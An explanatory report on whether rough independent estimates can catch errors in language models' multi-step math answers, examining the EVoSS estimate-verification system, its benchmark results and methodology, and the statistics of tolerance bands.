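# Estimation-based checks on language-model answers: whether rough independent estimates can catch errors in multi-step numerical reasoning

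## What an estimate check is and where the idea comes from

An estimate check tests a calculated answer by comparing it with a separate rough estimate of the same quantity. A large gap between the two suggests an error. Suppose a teacher buys 19 notebooks at $2.85 each and the calculator shows $541.50. Twenty notebooks at $3 would cost $60, so the displayed total is about nine times the estimate. The teacher has typed 28.5 instead of 2.85, and the right total is $54.15. The estimate was off by almost $6 but was still close enough to reveal the mistake, because a misplaced decimal point changes the result by a factor of ten.

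People have long used rough estimates to check their own sums. It is less clear whether a language model's own rough estimates can usefully help detect errors in its precise answers. Piehl, Wilson and colleagues (2025) built such a check into a system called EVoSS, described in *Solving Math Word Problems Using Estimation Verification and Equation Generation*, but few others have tested the idea directly.

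### Why exact computation is not enough

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. It produces the answer to a sum the same way it produces a letter or a poem, one piece at a time, and this process doesn't guarantee correct arithmetic. In *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026), an evaluation of models on word problems in Arabic dialects, one model added 175, 140 and 280 and got 695 instead of 595.

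Two remedies are common. One is step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps before it gives an answer. According to Piehl and colleagues, this often leads the model to correct slips along the way. The other is to have conventional software do all the arithmetic. The model writes either a short program for an interpreter to run or equations for a symbolic solver, which solves them exactly without using a language model. In this report, "precise pipeline" means the process that produces the exact answer, whichever method it uses.

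A solver does not miscalculate, but the model still has to turn the words of the problem into equations. Consider a problem that the psychologist Stephen Reed gave to college students and describes in Reed (2005), in *From Research to Practice and Back*. A small pipe fills an oil tank in 8 hours and a large pipe fills it in 4. How long do they take together? In an hour the small pipe fills an eighth of the tank and the large pipe a quarter, so the right equation is

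t/8 + t/4 = 1,

which gives t = 8/3, or 2 hours 40 minutes. If a model instead writes t = (8 + 4)/2, the solver returns 6, exactly and without complaint. It knows nothing about pipes. A mistake of this kind, made in turning words into equations or code, is a translation error, and exact computation simply carries it through to the answer.

Translation errors, in which a model sets up the problem incorrectly, were the most common type found in a manual analysis of the Emirati and Jordanian parts of the dialect test. Models misread percentages, proportions, or expressions such as "double". *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) also lists equations set up wrongly from misread conditions separately from miscalculations and unit errors.

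The same thing happens in bigger programs. *Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models* (2025) covers model-written code for partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat change over space and time. The interpreter stops at a syntax error but not when a program solves the wrong equation, and most of the failures in that work were of the second kind. One program was supposed to simulate a substance that spreads out and drifts with a current. It got the spreading right but left out the drift. A rough estimate might well have helped, since multiplying the current's speed by the elapsed time gives roughly how far the substance should have moved.

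### The four outcomes of a check

"Too far apart" needs a definition. The usual device is a tolerance band around the computed answer, with a half-width α written as a share of that answer. If A is the computed answer and E the estimate, the answer passes when

|E − A| ≤ α × A

and the check flags it otherwise. With α at 50%, the total of $541.50 would need an estimate between about $271 and $812, and $60 is nowhere near. The correct total of $54.15 needs one between about $27 and $81, so it passes.

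Any check on an answer that is either right or wrong has four possible outcomes, and the pipe problem can produce all of them. Someone who reasons that two pipes must beat the faster pipe's 4 hours by a fair margin may guess two and a half hours. Someone who averages the two times will guess 6. With α again at 50%:

| Computed answer | Estimate | Estimates that would pass | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
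| 2 h 40 min (right) | 2.5 h | 1 h 20 min to 4 h | Right answer passed |
| 6 h (wrong) | 2.5 h | 3 h to 9 h | Error caught |
| 2 h 40 min (right) | 6 h | 1 h 20 min to 4 h | False alarm |
| 6 h (wrong) | 6 h | 3 h to 9 h | Error missed |

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a check is informative only to the extent that its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. A check that flags every answer catches every error but also flags every right answer, and one that flags answers by coin toss catches half the errors and flags half the right answers.

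A flag's usefulness also depends on how often the pipeline is wrong. Suppose a pipeline gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a check has a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The check flags 150 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are correct. Of the 770 answers that pass, 50 are wrong, or 6.5%, compared with 20% before the check. If a better pipeline gets only 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, the same check catches 15 errors and raises 98 false alarms, so nearly nine in ten of its flags are false.

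The gap between 2.5 and 6 does not show which number is wrong or what the exact answer should be. After flagging an answer, a system therefore needs a separate repair step, such as solving the problem again. If the flagged answer was correct, a poor repair step can replace it with a wrong one.

### A habit from the classroom

Piehl and colleagues took their idea from schoolteachers, who have long told pupils to check a finished answer against an estimate. The publications they cite for this advice go back to the 1960s and include a booklet of problem-solving hints from the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics.

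The US Department of Education's *What Works* (1987), a digest of research for parents and teachers, justifies the advice on the grounds that a pupil who can estimate an answer has understood the problem and will reject an unreasonable answer. It also breaks estimation into teachable steps. Good estimators round numbers to manageable ones, rearrange multi-step problems to make them easier to estimate, and adjust two numbers in opposite directions so that the errors partly cancel. For the notebooks, 20 times $2.80 gives $56, which is closer than the $60 from rounding both numbers up.

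*Teaching Estimation Strategies* (2019), a guide for teachers, says estimation has become critical because of the spread of calculators and microcomputers. Students who lack a sense of how numbers relate cannot judge whether a computer's output is reasonable. Researchers have tested people's ability to do this by giving them a calculator programmed to give wrong answers. The check is stranger with a language model because the same model produces both the answer and the estimate.

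The Department of Education and Piehl and colleagues both cite Reed's 1984 study, *Estimating Answers to Algebra Word Problems*. It is awkward support for the practice because, by Reed's later account, it examined how well college students estimate, and they estimated badly. On problems like the one with the pipes, a third of the students gave an arithmetic average, such as 6 hours, although half the students had taken college algebra. Reed was alarmed at how many estimates implied that two pipes together would take longer than the faster pipe alone.

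In another of the 1984 problems, a plane flies out at 150 miles per hour and back at 300, and students have to find the average speed of the round trip. The plane spends twice as long at the lower speed, so the answer is 2/3 × 150 + 1/3 × 300 = 200. Most students take the simple average, 225. Reed and a colleague later gave a problem of this type to an intermediate algebra class, and none of the 25 students got it right.

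Averaging is the wrong rule in both problems, but it makes the filling time 125% too high and the speed only 12.5% too high, at 225 instead of 200. A check with a loose tolerance would accept either speed as a match for the other.

Reed responded by teaching estimation. Students watched a simulation of the two pipes filling a tank and compared it with one of the faster pipe alone. Their estimates improved only after several rounds of redesign, which included showing both simulations at once and asking for an estimate after each. The study is therefore evidence that estimating the answer to a word problem is a distinct skill, and that people who lack it make systematic errors. By Reed's account, the study did not measure how many wrong answers an estimate would catch.

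### Sanity checks and Fermi estimates

NunoSempere (2023), in *Estimation for sanity checks*, distinguishes two uses of rough estimates. A sanity check is a quick test of whether something is clearly off, while a Fermi estimate is an attempt to arrive at a quantity of interest. Fermi estimates are named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for making good approximations from very little data and who estimated the strength of the first atomic bomb test.

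In one of the essay's examples, the author evaluated an online encyclopedia and worked out what its writer earned per word. The figure was roughly in line with pay in other industries, so the author moved on to other questions. A wildly high figure would have been a reason to investigate further. Passing the check showed very little about whether the encyclopedia was worth its cost. Similarly, a computed answer that passes an estimate check is not clearly wrong, but it hasn't been confirmed.

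Someone also has to decide what counts as clearly off. In another example, a charity lets children send photos to parents in prison for $2.50 per photo. By NunoSempere's arithmetic, the same money would buy about 12 days of human life if given to a charity that distributes malaria nets, and the essay treats this as a failed check. A commenter found the price acceptable given the same numbers. In an estimate check, someone makes this decision in advance by choosing α.

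An estimate check borrows from both practices. The model produces a number, as in a Fermi estimate, but the number is used only to pass or flag an answer. Fermi problems also usually require guessing facts that aren't given, whereas a school word problem states its quantities, and the estimator only has to understand how they relate and round them. A model could therefore be good at Fermi problems but poor at estimating answers to word problems, or the reverse.

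Some sanity checks need no estimate. If the faster of two pipes takes 4 hours alone, the two together cannot take longer, so any answer above 4 hours is wrong, whatever the tolerance band. Reed taught a similar limit for round trips, where the average speed cannot exceed twice the slower speed. Where such limits exist, they are more definite than an estimate, but someone has to notice them.

### What the check depends on

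An estimate check can only catch an error large enough to stand out. Piehl and colleagues expect translation errors to stand out because, in their view, the equations are either entirely right or lead to a significantly wrong answer. This is often true. Suppose a college has 600 students, six for every professor. The right equation, S = 6P, gives 100 professors. Reversing it to 6S = P, a well-known mistake among algebra students, gives 3,600, which is wrong by a factor of 36. But some translation errors barely change the result. If a shop takes 10% off a $100 coat and then 10% off the reduced price, the coat ends up at $81. A model that reads this as 20% off gets $80, and a rough estimate can't distinguish the two. A rough estimate would probably also miss the faulty sum from the dialect test, since a sensible estimate of 600 is within 14% of the wrong total of 695.

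The estimate must also be good enough, and people often estimate poorly. *Solving Math Problems Approximately*, a study of how estimation skill develops, recommends estimation as a sanity check on calculator results but notes that children are poor estimators and that many adults are not good at it either. *Computational Estimation Skill of College Students* (Hanson and Hogan, 2000) reports a test of 77 students under time pressure. Most did well at adding and subtracting whole numbers, but they did badly at multiplying and dividing decimals and at subtracting fractions. They were also better at computing answers than at estimating them. For people like these, a check would often compare a correct answer with a bad estimate. Widening the tolerance band reduces the resulting false alarms but lets more errors through.

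Finally, the answer and the estimate must not fail together. Ideally, their errors are independent, so a mistake in one does not make the same mistake more likely in the other. Even in people, exact calculation and estimation may not be separate abilities. *Do Exact Calculation and Computation Estimation Reflect the Same Skills?* describes this as still debated, and cites research on addition in which children aged five to nine who did better at one also tended to do better at the other. Shared errors are a greater concern with a language model, because the same model reads the same words to produce both the answer and the estimate.

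Reed's pipes problem shows how much the check depends on the estimate going wrong independently of the precise pipeline. Suppose the pipeline wrongly returns 6 hours, and a third of all estimates are also 6, as with the college students, while the rest are sensible. If the errors are independent, the check catches this one two times in three. But if whatever led the model to average the times in its equation also leads it to average them in its estimate, the check never catches the error.

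## Checking an equation solver against the model's own estimate

EVoSS is the most direct test of an estimate check so far. A language model writes equations, a symbolic solver solves them, and the same model then makes a rough estimate to compare with the solver's answer. Piehl and colleagues ran it on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already dated when they presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning Applications.

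### From word problem to accepted answer

First, the model splits the problem into statements and the question it has to answer, and drops details that might get in the way. Next it turns the statements into equations, following a short set of rules and three worked examples. The notation for the equations comes from He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers*, who had a model name each unknown and add one equation at a time. If two footballers have 10 years of experience between them and one has 3 years more than the other, the model writes

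a + b = 10 and b = a + 3

and leaves the rest to the solver, which returns a = 3.5. The model never has to rearrange anything.

The solver is SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. When it can't find an answer, for example because the equations have no unique solution, EVoSS asks the model for new equations and reminds it of the rule it broke. After three failed attempts, the model solves the last set of equations itself. This fallback is probably weak. When He-Yueya and colleagues asked an older model, Codex, to solve its own equations, it got 22.4% of a set of school problems right, compared with 69.4% when SymPy solved the equations.

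Once the equation solver has computed an answer, the model goes back to the split-up problem and estimates the result. EVoSS accepts the computed answer if the estimate is within α percent of it. Piehl and colleagues found that an α of 40 or 50 worked best, depending on the problems.

If the estimate is further away, EVoSS starts the repair step. It gives the model the question again with the estimate as a hint, and the model answers directly instead of writing equations for the solver. EVoSS accepts an answer that has come up at least twice in three tries. The solver's answer seems to count as one of the tries, so a flagged answer can still be accepted if the model reaches it again. The paper doesn't specify whether the estimate also counts, or what happens when three tries produce three different answers.

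### The price of a monthly pass

One of the paper's examples shows what the check can do. A monthly light-rail pass is "1.2 times cheaper" than a bundle of 20 day passes, and the bundle costs $10 more than the pass. How much is the pass? If the pass costs a dollars and the bundle costs b dollars, then b = 1.2a and b = a + 10, so 0.2a = 10 and the pass costs $50.

When GPT-3.5-turbo had to answer directly, without showing any steps, it said $30. When it reasoned step by step, it wrote

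x = 1.2(x + 10),

which makes the pass dearer than the bundle. Solved correctly, this equation gives x = −60. But the model also lost a minus sign on the way and ended up with $60.

EVoSS's estimate was $50. Here is how that estimate would treat each of these answers with α at 50%:

| Computed answer | How it arises | Gap from the estimate | Gap as a share of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
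| 50 | Right equations | 0 | 0% | Passes |
| 30 | Direct answer | 20 | 67% | Flagged |
| 60 | Misread equation and a lost minus sign | 10 | 17% | Passes |
| −60 | Misread equation, solved exactly | 110 | 183% | Flagged |

The last two rows contain the same misreading. The second mistake, a dropped minus sign, turned an absurd price into a believable one that the check would accept. A solver doesn't drop minus signs, so it returns −60 for the misread equation and the error is obvious. In this case exact computation makes a translation error easier to catch, though a negative price can be rejected without an estimate.

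### What the experiments found

Piehl and colleagues tested EVoSS on three existing sets of math problems. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school problems that usually take several steps. SVAMP has 1,000 simpler problems that need at most two operations. Algebra, which He-Yueya and colleagues collected from two open-access textbooks, has 222 problems and excludes geometry, graphs and inequalities. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.001 of the true value.

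The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last row shows zero-shot chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step without worked examples.

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EVoSS: solver, estimate check and repair | 82.2 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| Solver without the check | 69.9 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
| Check without the solver | 74.1 | 85.0 | 76.1 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 78.6 | 82.7 | 82.8 |

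Adding the check and the repair step to the solver raised accuracy by 12.3 points on GSM8K, 8.6 on SVAMP and 13.1 on Algebra, where it eliminated nearly two-thirds of the solver's errors.

In Piehl and colleagues' tests, however, the solver alone did worse than plain step-by-step reasoning on all three sets. With Codex, an older model, He-Yueya and colleagues had found that the solver beat chain of thought by about 7 points on GSM8K and 28 on Algebra. The solver's scores hardly changed between the two studies (69.4% and 69.9% on GSM8K, 76.3% and 79.7% on Algebra), but GPT-3.5-turbo was much better than Codex at reasoning in ordinary text. Full EVoSS still beat zero-shot chain of thought by 3.6, 6.7 and 10.0 points on the three sets.

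### Detection or repair?

The paper doesn't report how many answers the check flagged, or how many of those were wrong. So it gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The accuracy figures do put a floor under one of them. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong before the check, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Let r be the share of flagged wrong answers that the repair step puts right, and h the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. Then

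gain in accuracy = w × d × r − (1 − w) × f × h.

The repair step can't fix an answer that the check didn't flag. Even if it fixed every flagged error and spoiled no correct answers, d, the share of wrong answers flagged, would have to be at least the accuracy gain divided by w, the solver's error rate. That minimum is 12.3/30.1, or 41%, on GSM8K, 45% on SVAMP and 65% on Algebra. This assumes the solver made about the same number of errors in the runs with and without the check.

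These floors are of little use without the false-alarm rate. For every 1,000 GSM8K problems, the solver alone gets 699 right and full EVoSS gets 822. Two very different checks could produce that result. The numbers below are invented, except for the totals.

| | Selective check | Check that flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, out of 301 | 180 | 301 |
| Right answers flagged, out of 699 | 35 | 699 |
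| Wrong answers put right | 126 | 180 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 57 |
| Right answers at the end | 822 | 822 |

The first column assumes the estimate is good at finding errors, while the second assumes it finds none and the whole gain comes from solving every problem again. The second case is somewhat plausible. EVoSS accepts an answer only when it recurs, which protects many right answers from an unnecessary second attempt. Repeated solving without any estimate, as in self-consistency, also raised the solver's accuracy on all three sets.

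The repair step also changes the method, dropping the equations and letting the model answer in ordinary text, which GPT-3.5-turbo was better at. On GSM8K, replacing all of the solver's answers with chain-of-thought answers would have gained 8.7 of the 12.3 points that EVoSS gained. The same swap would have gained only 1.9 of the 8.6 points on SVAMP and 3.1 of the 13.1 on Algebra, so on those two sets combining the methods clearly did more than switching. That could be because the estimates were good at flagging which answers to redo, or because agreement between two different methods is a good sign that an answer is right.

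A fairly simple experiment would help separate these explanations by sending the same number of answers to the repair step but choosing them at random. If accuracy rose nearly as much, the estimates would be of little use for finding errors. Another version would keep the flags but leave out the hint, since a good estimate might help the model solve the problem even if comparing it with the solver's answer were useless. The paper includes neither experiment, but its code and results are in a public repository, and anyone who reruns the code could count the flags.

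How well a repair works may also depend on how much information a flag gives the model. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a SymPy check that runs while the model is still reasoning and uses no estimate. It numerically computes both sides of each mathematical claim the model writes and interrupts only if the values differ. A failed check identifies the particular claim and can supply the two values. A flag in EVoSS applies to the whole answer and gives the model only the estimate to work from. If EVoSS's repairs often fail, the detection rate must be well above the floors calculated earlier, which assume that every repair succeeds.

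### Settings chosen on the test problems

Two settings affect the scores. One is α. The other is the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Piehl and colleagues tried three values of α, all at a temperature of 0.7:

| Problem set | Score with α at 40% | Score with α at 50% | Score with α at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.0 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| SVAMP | 85.3 | 87.9 | 83.9 |
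| Algebra | 88.3 | 87.8 | 87.3 |

They then tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Scores were best at 0.4 on every set, and they report those scores as their main results.

The paper mentions no separate problems for choosing these settings. Its GSM8K set has 1,319 problems, the size of the standard test set according to He-Yueya and colleagues. Piehl and colleagues therefore appear to have chosen both settings by testing on the same problems they used for their final scores. This tends to overstate a method's performance, because some of the best setting's advantage is luck that wouldn't carry over to new problems.

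Some of the differences between settings may be due to chance. On Algebra, an α of 40% beat 50% by one problem out of 222. On SVAMP, accuracy fell by 4 points when α went from 50% to 60%, a change that only affects answers whose estimates are between 50% and 60% away. For the wider band to have caused the drop, the repair step would have had to fix at least 40 wrong answers in that range when α was 50%. Random variation between runs seems more likely. Scores on Algebra also varied unevenly with temperature. EVoSS scored 88.7% at 0.1, 92.8% at 0.4 and 88.3% at 0.7, and the paper gives only one score for each.

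Even the lowest EVoSS scores in the table above are higher than the solver's alone, by 8.1 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on SVAMP and 7.6 on Algebra, so none of this accounts for the gain over the solver. But it does weaken the comparison with other methods. With α at 40% and a temperature of 0.7, EVoSS scored 78.0% on GSM8K, slightly below the 78.6% for zero-shot chain of thought.

That 78.6% also seems to come from another paper. It is one of six GSM8K scores for rival methods that match, to the decimal, those in *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (Wu, Shen and Jiang, 2024), which used a particular version of GPT-3.5-turbo at a temperature of 0.7. If Piehl and colleagues took the scores from there, they compared their own method at its best temperature with rivals at a fixed one. EVoSS scored 80.0% on GSM8K at 0.7 with its best α, which reduces its lead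 over zero-shot chain of thought from 3.6 points to 1.4.

### A rival that works before the answer

Piehl and colleagues claim the best results to date on SVAMP and Algebra, but not on GSM8K, where a method called I3C scored 84.3% in their table, about two points above EVoSS.

I3C, a method from Wu and colleagues, is meant to prevent misreadings. Suppose a problem gives Steve's height, the amount he grows, and Mary's height of 5 feet, and the question is how tall Steve is now. I3C identifies statements that seem only loosely related to the question and prompts the model to judge whether each one matters. The model then solves the problem using those judgments, with no check at the end. I3C doesn't prevent all misreadings. On the monthly-pass problem, it produced the same wrong equation as plain chain of thought.

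Wu and colleagues also built a stronger version, I3C-Select, which adds worked examples of especially confusing problems. It scored 88.9% on GSM8K, 6.7 points higher than EVoSS, and 89.9% on SVAMP, half a point higher. The SVAMP difference may not be meaningful. Piehl and colleagues leave I3C-Select out of their comparison.

Small differences in SVAMP scores deserve little weight. Piehl and colleagues found that many of its questions were wrong, ambiguous or impossible, and they corrected 50 of the 1,000. Every method they reran on the corrected set, SVAMPClean, scored one to three points higher. EVoSS went from 89.4% to 90.5%. In their comparison on the original SVAMP, EVoSS led the next-best method, which has the model write a program instead of equations, by 1.2 points.

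### Trigonometry

The most striking result is on Trig300, where EVoSS solved 65.5% of the problems, compared with 17% for I3C, 10.7% for zero-shot chain of thought, and 4% for the model answering directly. Piehl and colleagues wrote the set's 300 trigonometry problems themselves, imitating textbook questions and then varying what each one gives and asks. For example, one question gives the length and incline of a treadmill and asks how much higher its front is than its back, and its variants ask for the angle or the length instead.

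Much of the gap probably reflects access to software that can compute a tangent, though the paper presents the result as evidence that estimation verification works beyond the four basic operations. The rival methods had no solver, and most of these problems need a sine, cosine or tangent to several decimal places. One asks for the height of a tree whose top is at a 40-degree angle of elevation from 150 feet away. The answer is 125.865 feet. A model that sets this up correctly but uses 0.84 for the tangent of 40 degrees gets 126, which counts as wrong.

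The paper gives no Trig300 score for the solver without the check, so the check's contribution there is unknown. It may be small, because the model has to answer without the solver after a flag, and models without a solver rarely got these problems right. If a bad estimate flagged a correct answer, the model would usually have to produce that answer again, accurate to the third decimal, for it to remain the final answer.

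The same mistake can be easy to catch with an estimate in one problem and very hard to catch in another. A 10-metre ladder at an angle of 12 degrees to a wall reaches 10 × cos 12°, or 9.8 metres, up the wall. If a model writes sine instead of cosine, the solver returns 2.1. The ladder is almost upright, so a good estimate will be close to 10, and the check will flag the answer. In another problem, a plane flies 26 miles on a course 48 degrees east of north, so it travels 26 × cos 48°, or 17.4 miles, north. Using sine gives 19.3, and a good estimate of 17 is only 12% below that.

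### Estimates that are not rough

Piehl and colleagues print two of the model's estimates in full, and both are complete second solutions rather than rough estimates. For the monthly pass, the model let x be the price, solved 1.2x = x + 10 and concluded that the pass costs "roughly $50". For the tree, it multiplied 150 by 0.84 and gave 125 feet. The slight rounding in the tree calculation is the only approximation in either solution.

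Two examples are too few to show how often this happened, but the problems are often so simple that a sensible estimate is likely to be the exact answer. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021) explains that SVAMP consists of variations on 100 simple arithmetic problems. In one of the originals, Allan brings two balloons to the park and Jake brings four, and the question is how many they have together. There is nothing to round in 2 + 4, so estimating the answer means calculating it.

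If most of the estimates were like this, EVoSS was comparing two attempts to solve the problem, one with a solver and one without. That can be a good way to find errors, but a wide tolerance band then makes little sense, because a 50% band would count exact solutions of $50 and $60 as agreeing. A fair test of rough estimation would need problems with awkward numbers, a prompt that stops the model from working out the full answer, and a record of the estimates. Piehl and colleagues hoped their method would help especially with large, unrounded numbers, but they don't report results for such problems separately.

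### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of EVoSS on a newer model. Piehl and colleagues warn that better models may need less help of this kind, and note that GPT-4 was already far more accurate than GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. If a model made fewer errors and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a larger share of the flags would be false.

The system built around a model can also make its answers less accurate. *Grading the Graders* (2026) tested a system that splits a problem in symbolic mathematics into parts, solves them, verifies the results with SymPy and recombines them. On a set of 20 problems, it got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while a language model on its own got all 20 right every time. The paper attributes the lower scores mainly to how the model split up the problems. The verifier did catch some individual errors. In one case, the model got a formula wrong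 in the middle of a solution and corrected it after one round of feedback from the verifier.

That system uses no estimates, and 20 problems is a small test. But EVoSS also depends on the model splitting up each problem correctly, because both the equations and the estimate start from that split. If the model drops an important detail at this stage, the solver and the estimate can agree on the wrong answer.

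## Which wrong answers a tolerance band can catch

The formula for the tolerance band determines how wrong an answer can be and still pass. Suppose the estimate is perfect, so that E equals the true value T. A computed answer A then passes when

|T − A| ≤ α × A.

If A is too low, the gap is T − A, and the condition works out as A ≥ T/(1 + α). If A is too high, the gap is A − T, and the condition becomes A ≤ T/(1 − α). Together, these give

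T/(1 + α) ≤ A ≤ T/(1 − α).

EVoSS worked best with α at 50% on two of its three problem sets. At that setting, the range runs from 0.67T to 2T. With a perfect estimate, the check would flag an answer 40% too low but pass one 90% too high. The range is lopsided because the band's width is a share of the computed answer, so higher answers get wider bands.

| α | Lowest answer that passes | Highest answer that passes |
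|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83T | 1.25T |
| 40% | 0.71T | 1.67T |
| 50% | 0.67T | 2T |
| 60% | 0.63T | 2.5T |
| 90% | 0.53T | 10T |

Raising α mostly raises the upper limit. At 100% the upper limit disappears, and an answer a million times too high would pass.

Measuring the gap as a share of the estimate instead doesn't solve this. With α at 50%, answers from 0.5T to 1.5T would pass, which is lopsided the other way. Comparing logarithms does solve it. The answer passes when

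|ln E − ln A| ≤ c,

which means that the larger of the two numbers is at most k times the smaller, where k = e^c. With k at 1.73, answers from 0.58T to 1.73T pass. The highest passing answer is three times the lowest, as with α at 50%, but the check now treats an answer that is k times too high and one that is k times too low in the same way.

Both versions need an adjustment for negative numbers. Logarithms only work for positive numbers, so a system has to compare the signs first. The percentage formula needs the absolute value of A on its right-hand side, or no negative answer can pass.

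### When the estimate is off too

To see how errors in the estimates affect the check, suppose each estimate is the true value T multiplied by a random factor whose natural logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. About two-thirds of estimates then fall between 0.74T and 1.35T, and an estimate is as likely to be double the true value as half of it. The standard deviation of 0.3 is an assumption, since the accuracy of real estimates depends on the model and the problem.

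If the computed answer is r times the true value, the check passes it when E/T lies between (1 − α)r and (1 + α)r. The share of such answers that the check flags is therefore

Φ(ln[(1 − α)r] / 0.3) + 1 − Φ(ln[(1 + α)r] / 0.3),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table gives the results for α at 50% and for the logarithmic version with k at 1.73.

| Computed answer | Share flagged, α at 50% | Share flagged, k at 1.73 |
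|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the true value | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Half the true value | 83% | 68% |
| 20% too low | 27% | 14% |
| Right | 10% | 7% |
| 20% too high | 7% | 12% |
| Twice the true value | 50% | 68% |
| Three times the true value | 91% | 97% |
| Ten times the true value | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The percentage version flags answers that are 20% too high less often than right ones. For a right answer, the band accepts estimates from 0.5T to 1.5T. Only 1.0% of estimates fall below that range, but 8.8% fall above it, because halving a number is a bigger change, as a ratio, than multiplying it by 1.5. The band therefore flags 9.8% of right answers. An answer that is 20% too high shifts the range to 0.6T to 1.8T, which leaves 4.4% of estimates too low and 2.5% too high, or about 7% in all. The rate is lowest for answers about 15% too high. A flag is therefore very slight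 evidence that an answer is right rather than too high by about this much.

More accurate estimates sharpen the check's cut-off but don't let it catch smaller errors. An answer of 2T is at the edge of the band, so the check flags it about half the time whether the standard deviation is 0.3 or 0.1. With the smaller standard deviation, false alarms almost disappear, and the check catches 99% of answers of 2.5T, up from 77%. But it then catches practically no answers that are 20% too high.

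Catching small errors requires a narrower band, which works only if the estimates are accurate. With the standard deviation at 0.3 and α at 20%, the check would flag 56% of answers that are 20% too high and 50% of right answers, which is barely better than chance.

### How many flags point to real errors

Flags become less reliable as the precise pipeline improves, because fewer errors are left to find. With w again for the share of answers that are wrong, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that point to real errors is

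wd / (wd + (1 − w)f).

Suppose a check flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If the pipeline is 90% accurate, 1,000 answers produce 150 flags, of which 60 (40%) are on wrong answers. At 98% accuracy, the same number of answers produces 110 flags, of which only 12 (11%) are on wrong answers.

With the more accurate pipeline, half the flags would be real errors only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 1.2% while the detection rate stayed at 60%. In the model above, that false-alarm rate requires an α of about 96%, which would pass an answer 25 times too high even if the estimate were perfect. The logarithmic version reaches the same rate with k at about 2.1, so it still catches nearly every answer that is wrong by a factor of ten.

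The detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. In the same model, with α at 50%, a detection rate of 60% could come from a pipeline where 57% of the wrong answers are ten times too high and the other 43% are 20% too high. If all the wrong answers were 20% too high, the detection rate would be 7%.

### One tree, four mistakes

The right answer to the Trig300 problem about the height of a tree is 150 × tan 40°, or 125.9 feet, and GPT-3.5-turbo estimated 125. With α at 50%, a check against that estimate would accept three of the four mistakes below.

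| Mistake | Computed height (feet) | Estimates that would pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.9 | 62.9 to 188.8 | Passes |
| Cosine instead of tangent | 114.9 | 57.5 to 172.4 | Passes |
| Sine instead of tangent | 96.4 | 48.2 to 144.6 | Passes |
| Dividing by the tangent instead of multiplying | 178.8 | 89.4 to 268.1 | Passes |
| Radians instead of degrees | −167.6 | −251.4 to −83.8 | Flagged |

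SymPy, the solver in EVoSS, takes angles in radians, and 40 degrees is about 0.7 radians. In the solution that Piehl and colleagues print, the model converts the angle. If it hadn't, the solver would have computed the tangent of 40 radians, which is negative, and so given the tree a negative height. The same mistake would be less obvious at 45 degrees, where the correct height is 150 feet and the unconverted angle gives 243 feet. Even if the estimate were exactly 150 feet, the tolerance band would accept 243.

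As with the ladder and the plane, the size of the other mistakes depends on the angle. The tangent of 40 degrees is 0.84, close enough to 1 that dividing by it instead of multiplying doesn't change the result very much. At 15 degrees the tree would be 40 feet tall, and dividing would give 560 feet, which any sensible estimate would expose as wrong. Using sine instead of tangent would give 39 feet, which is too close to the right answer for any rough estimate to rule out.

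With an α of 25%, the estimate of 125 would have caught both the sine error and the division error, since each gives an answer about 30% away from it. But this estimate was almost exact. With the less accurate estimates assumed in the model above, a 25% band would also flag 40% of right answers.

### Errors that exact arithmetic leaves behind

The errors a check has to deal with depend on what performs the arithmetic. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated reasoning mistakes from calculation mistakes. They replaced the numbers in 100 GSM8K questions with random ones from six size ranges, the largest being 1 million to 10 million. Whenever a model got a wrong answer, they had GPT-4o rewrite its reasoning as a program, then ran it. If the program gave the right answer, they counted the error as a miscalculated or miscopied number, and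 otherwise as a logical error. They reviewed 200 of these classifications by hand and found 197 correct.

The table gives the percentage of problems with each kind of error for three of the ten models, all from OpenAI. "Small" means that the new numbers had as many digits as the originals, which were all below 100, and "large" means that the new numbers were between 1 million and 10 million.

| Model | Logical, small | Logical, large | Non-logical, small | Non-logical, large |
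|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Larger numbers made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at arithmetic and a little worse at reasoning, even though the reasoning required was the same. Some smaller models declined more, with logical errors rising by 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B. o3-mini, tested on only 100 problems per range, hardly ever miscalculated, and almost all its errors were logical.

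A symbolic solver removes non-logical errors, except miscopied numbers, but leaves logical ones. On small numbers, almost all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors were logical, so there was very little bad arithmetic for a solver to prevent. This may help explain why adding a solver to that model didn't improve on plain step-by-step reasoning in the EVoSS tests.

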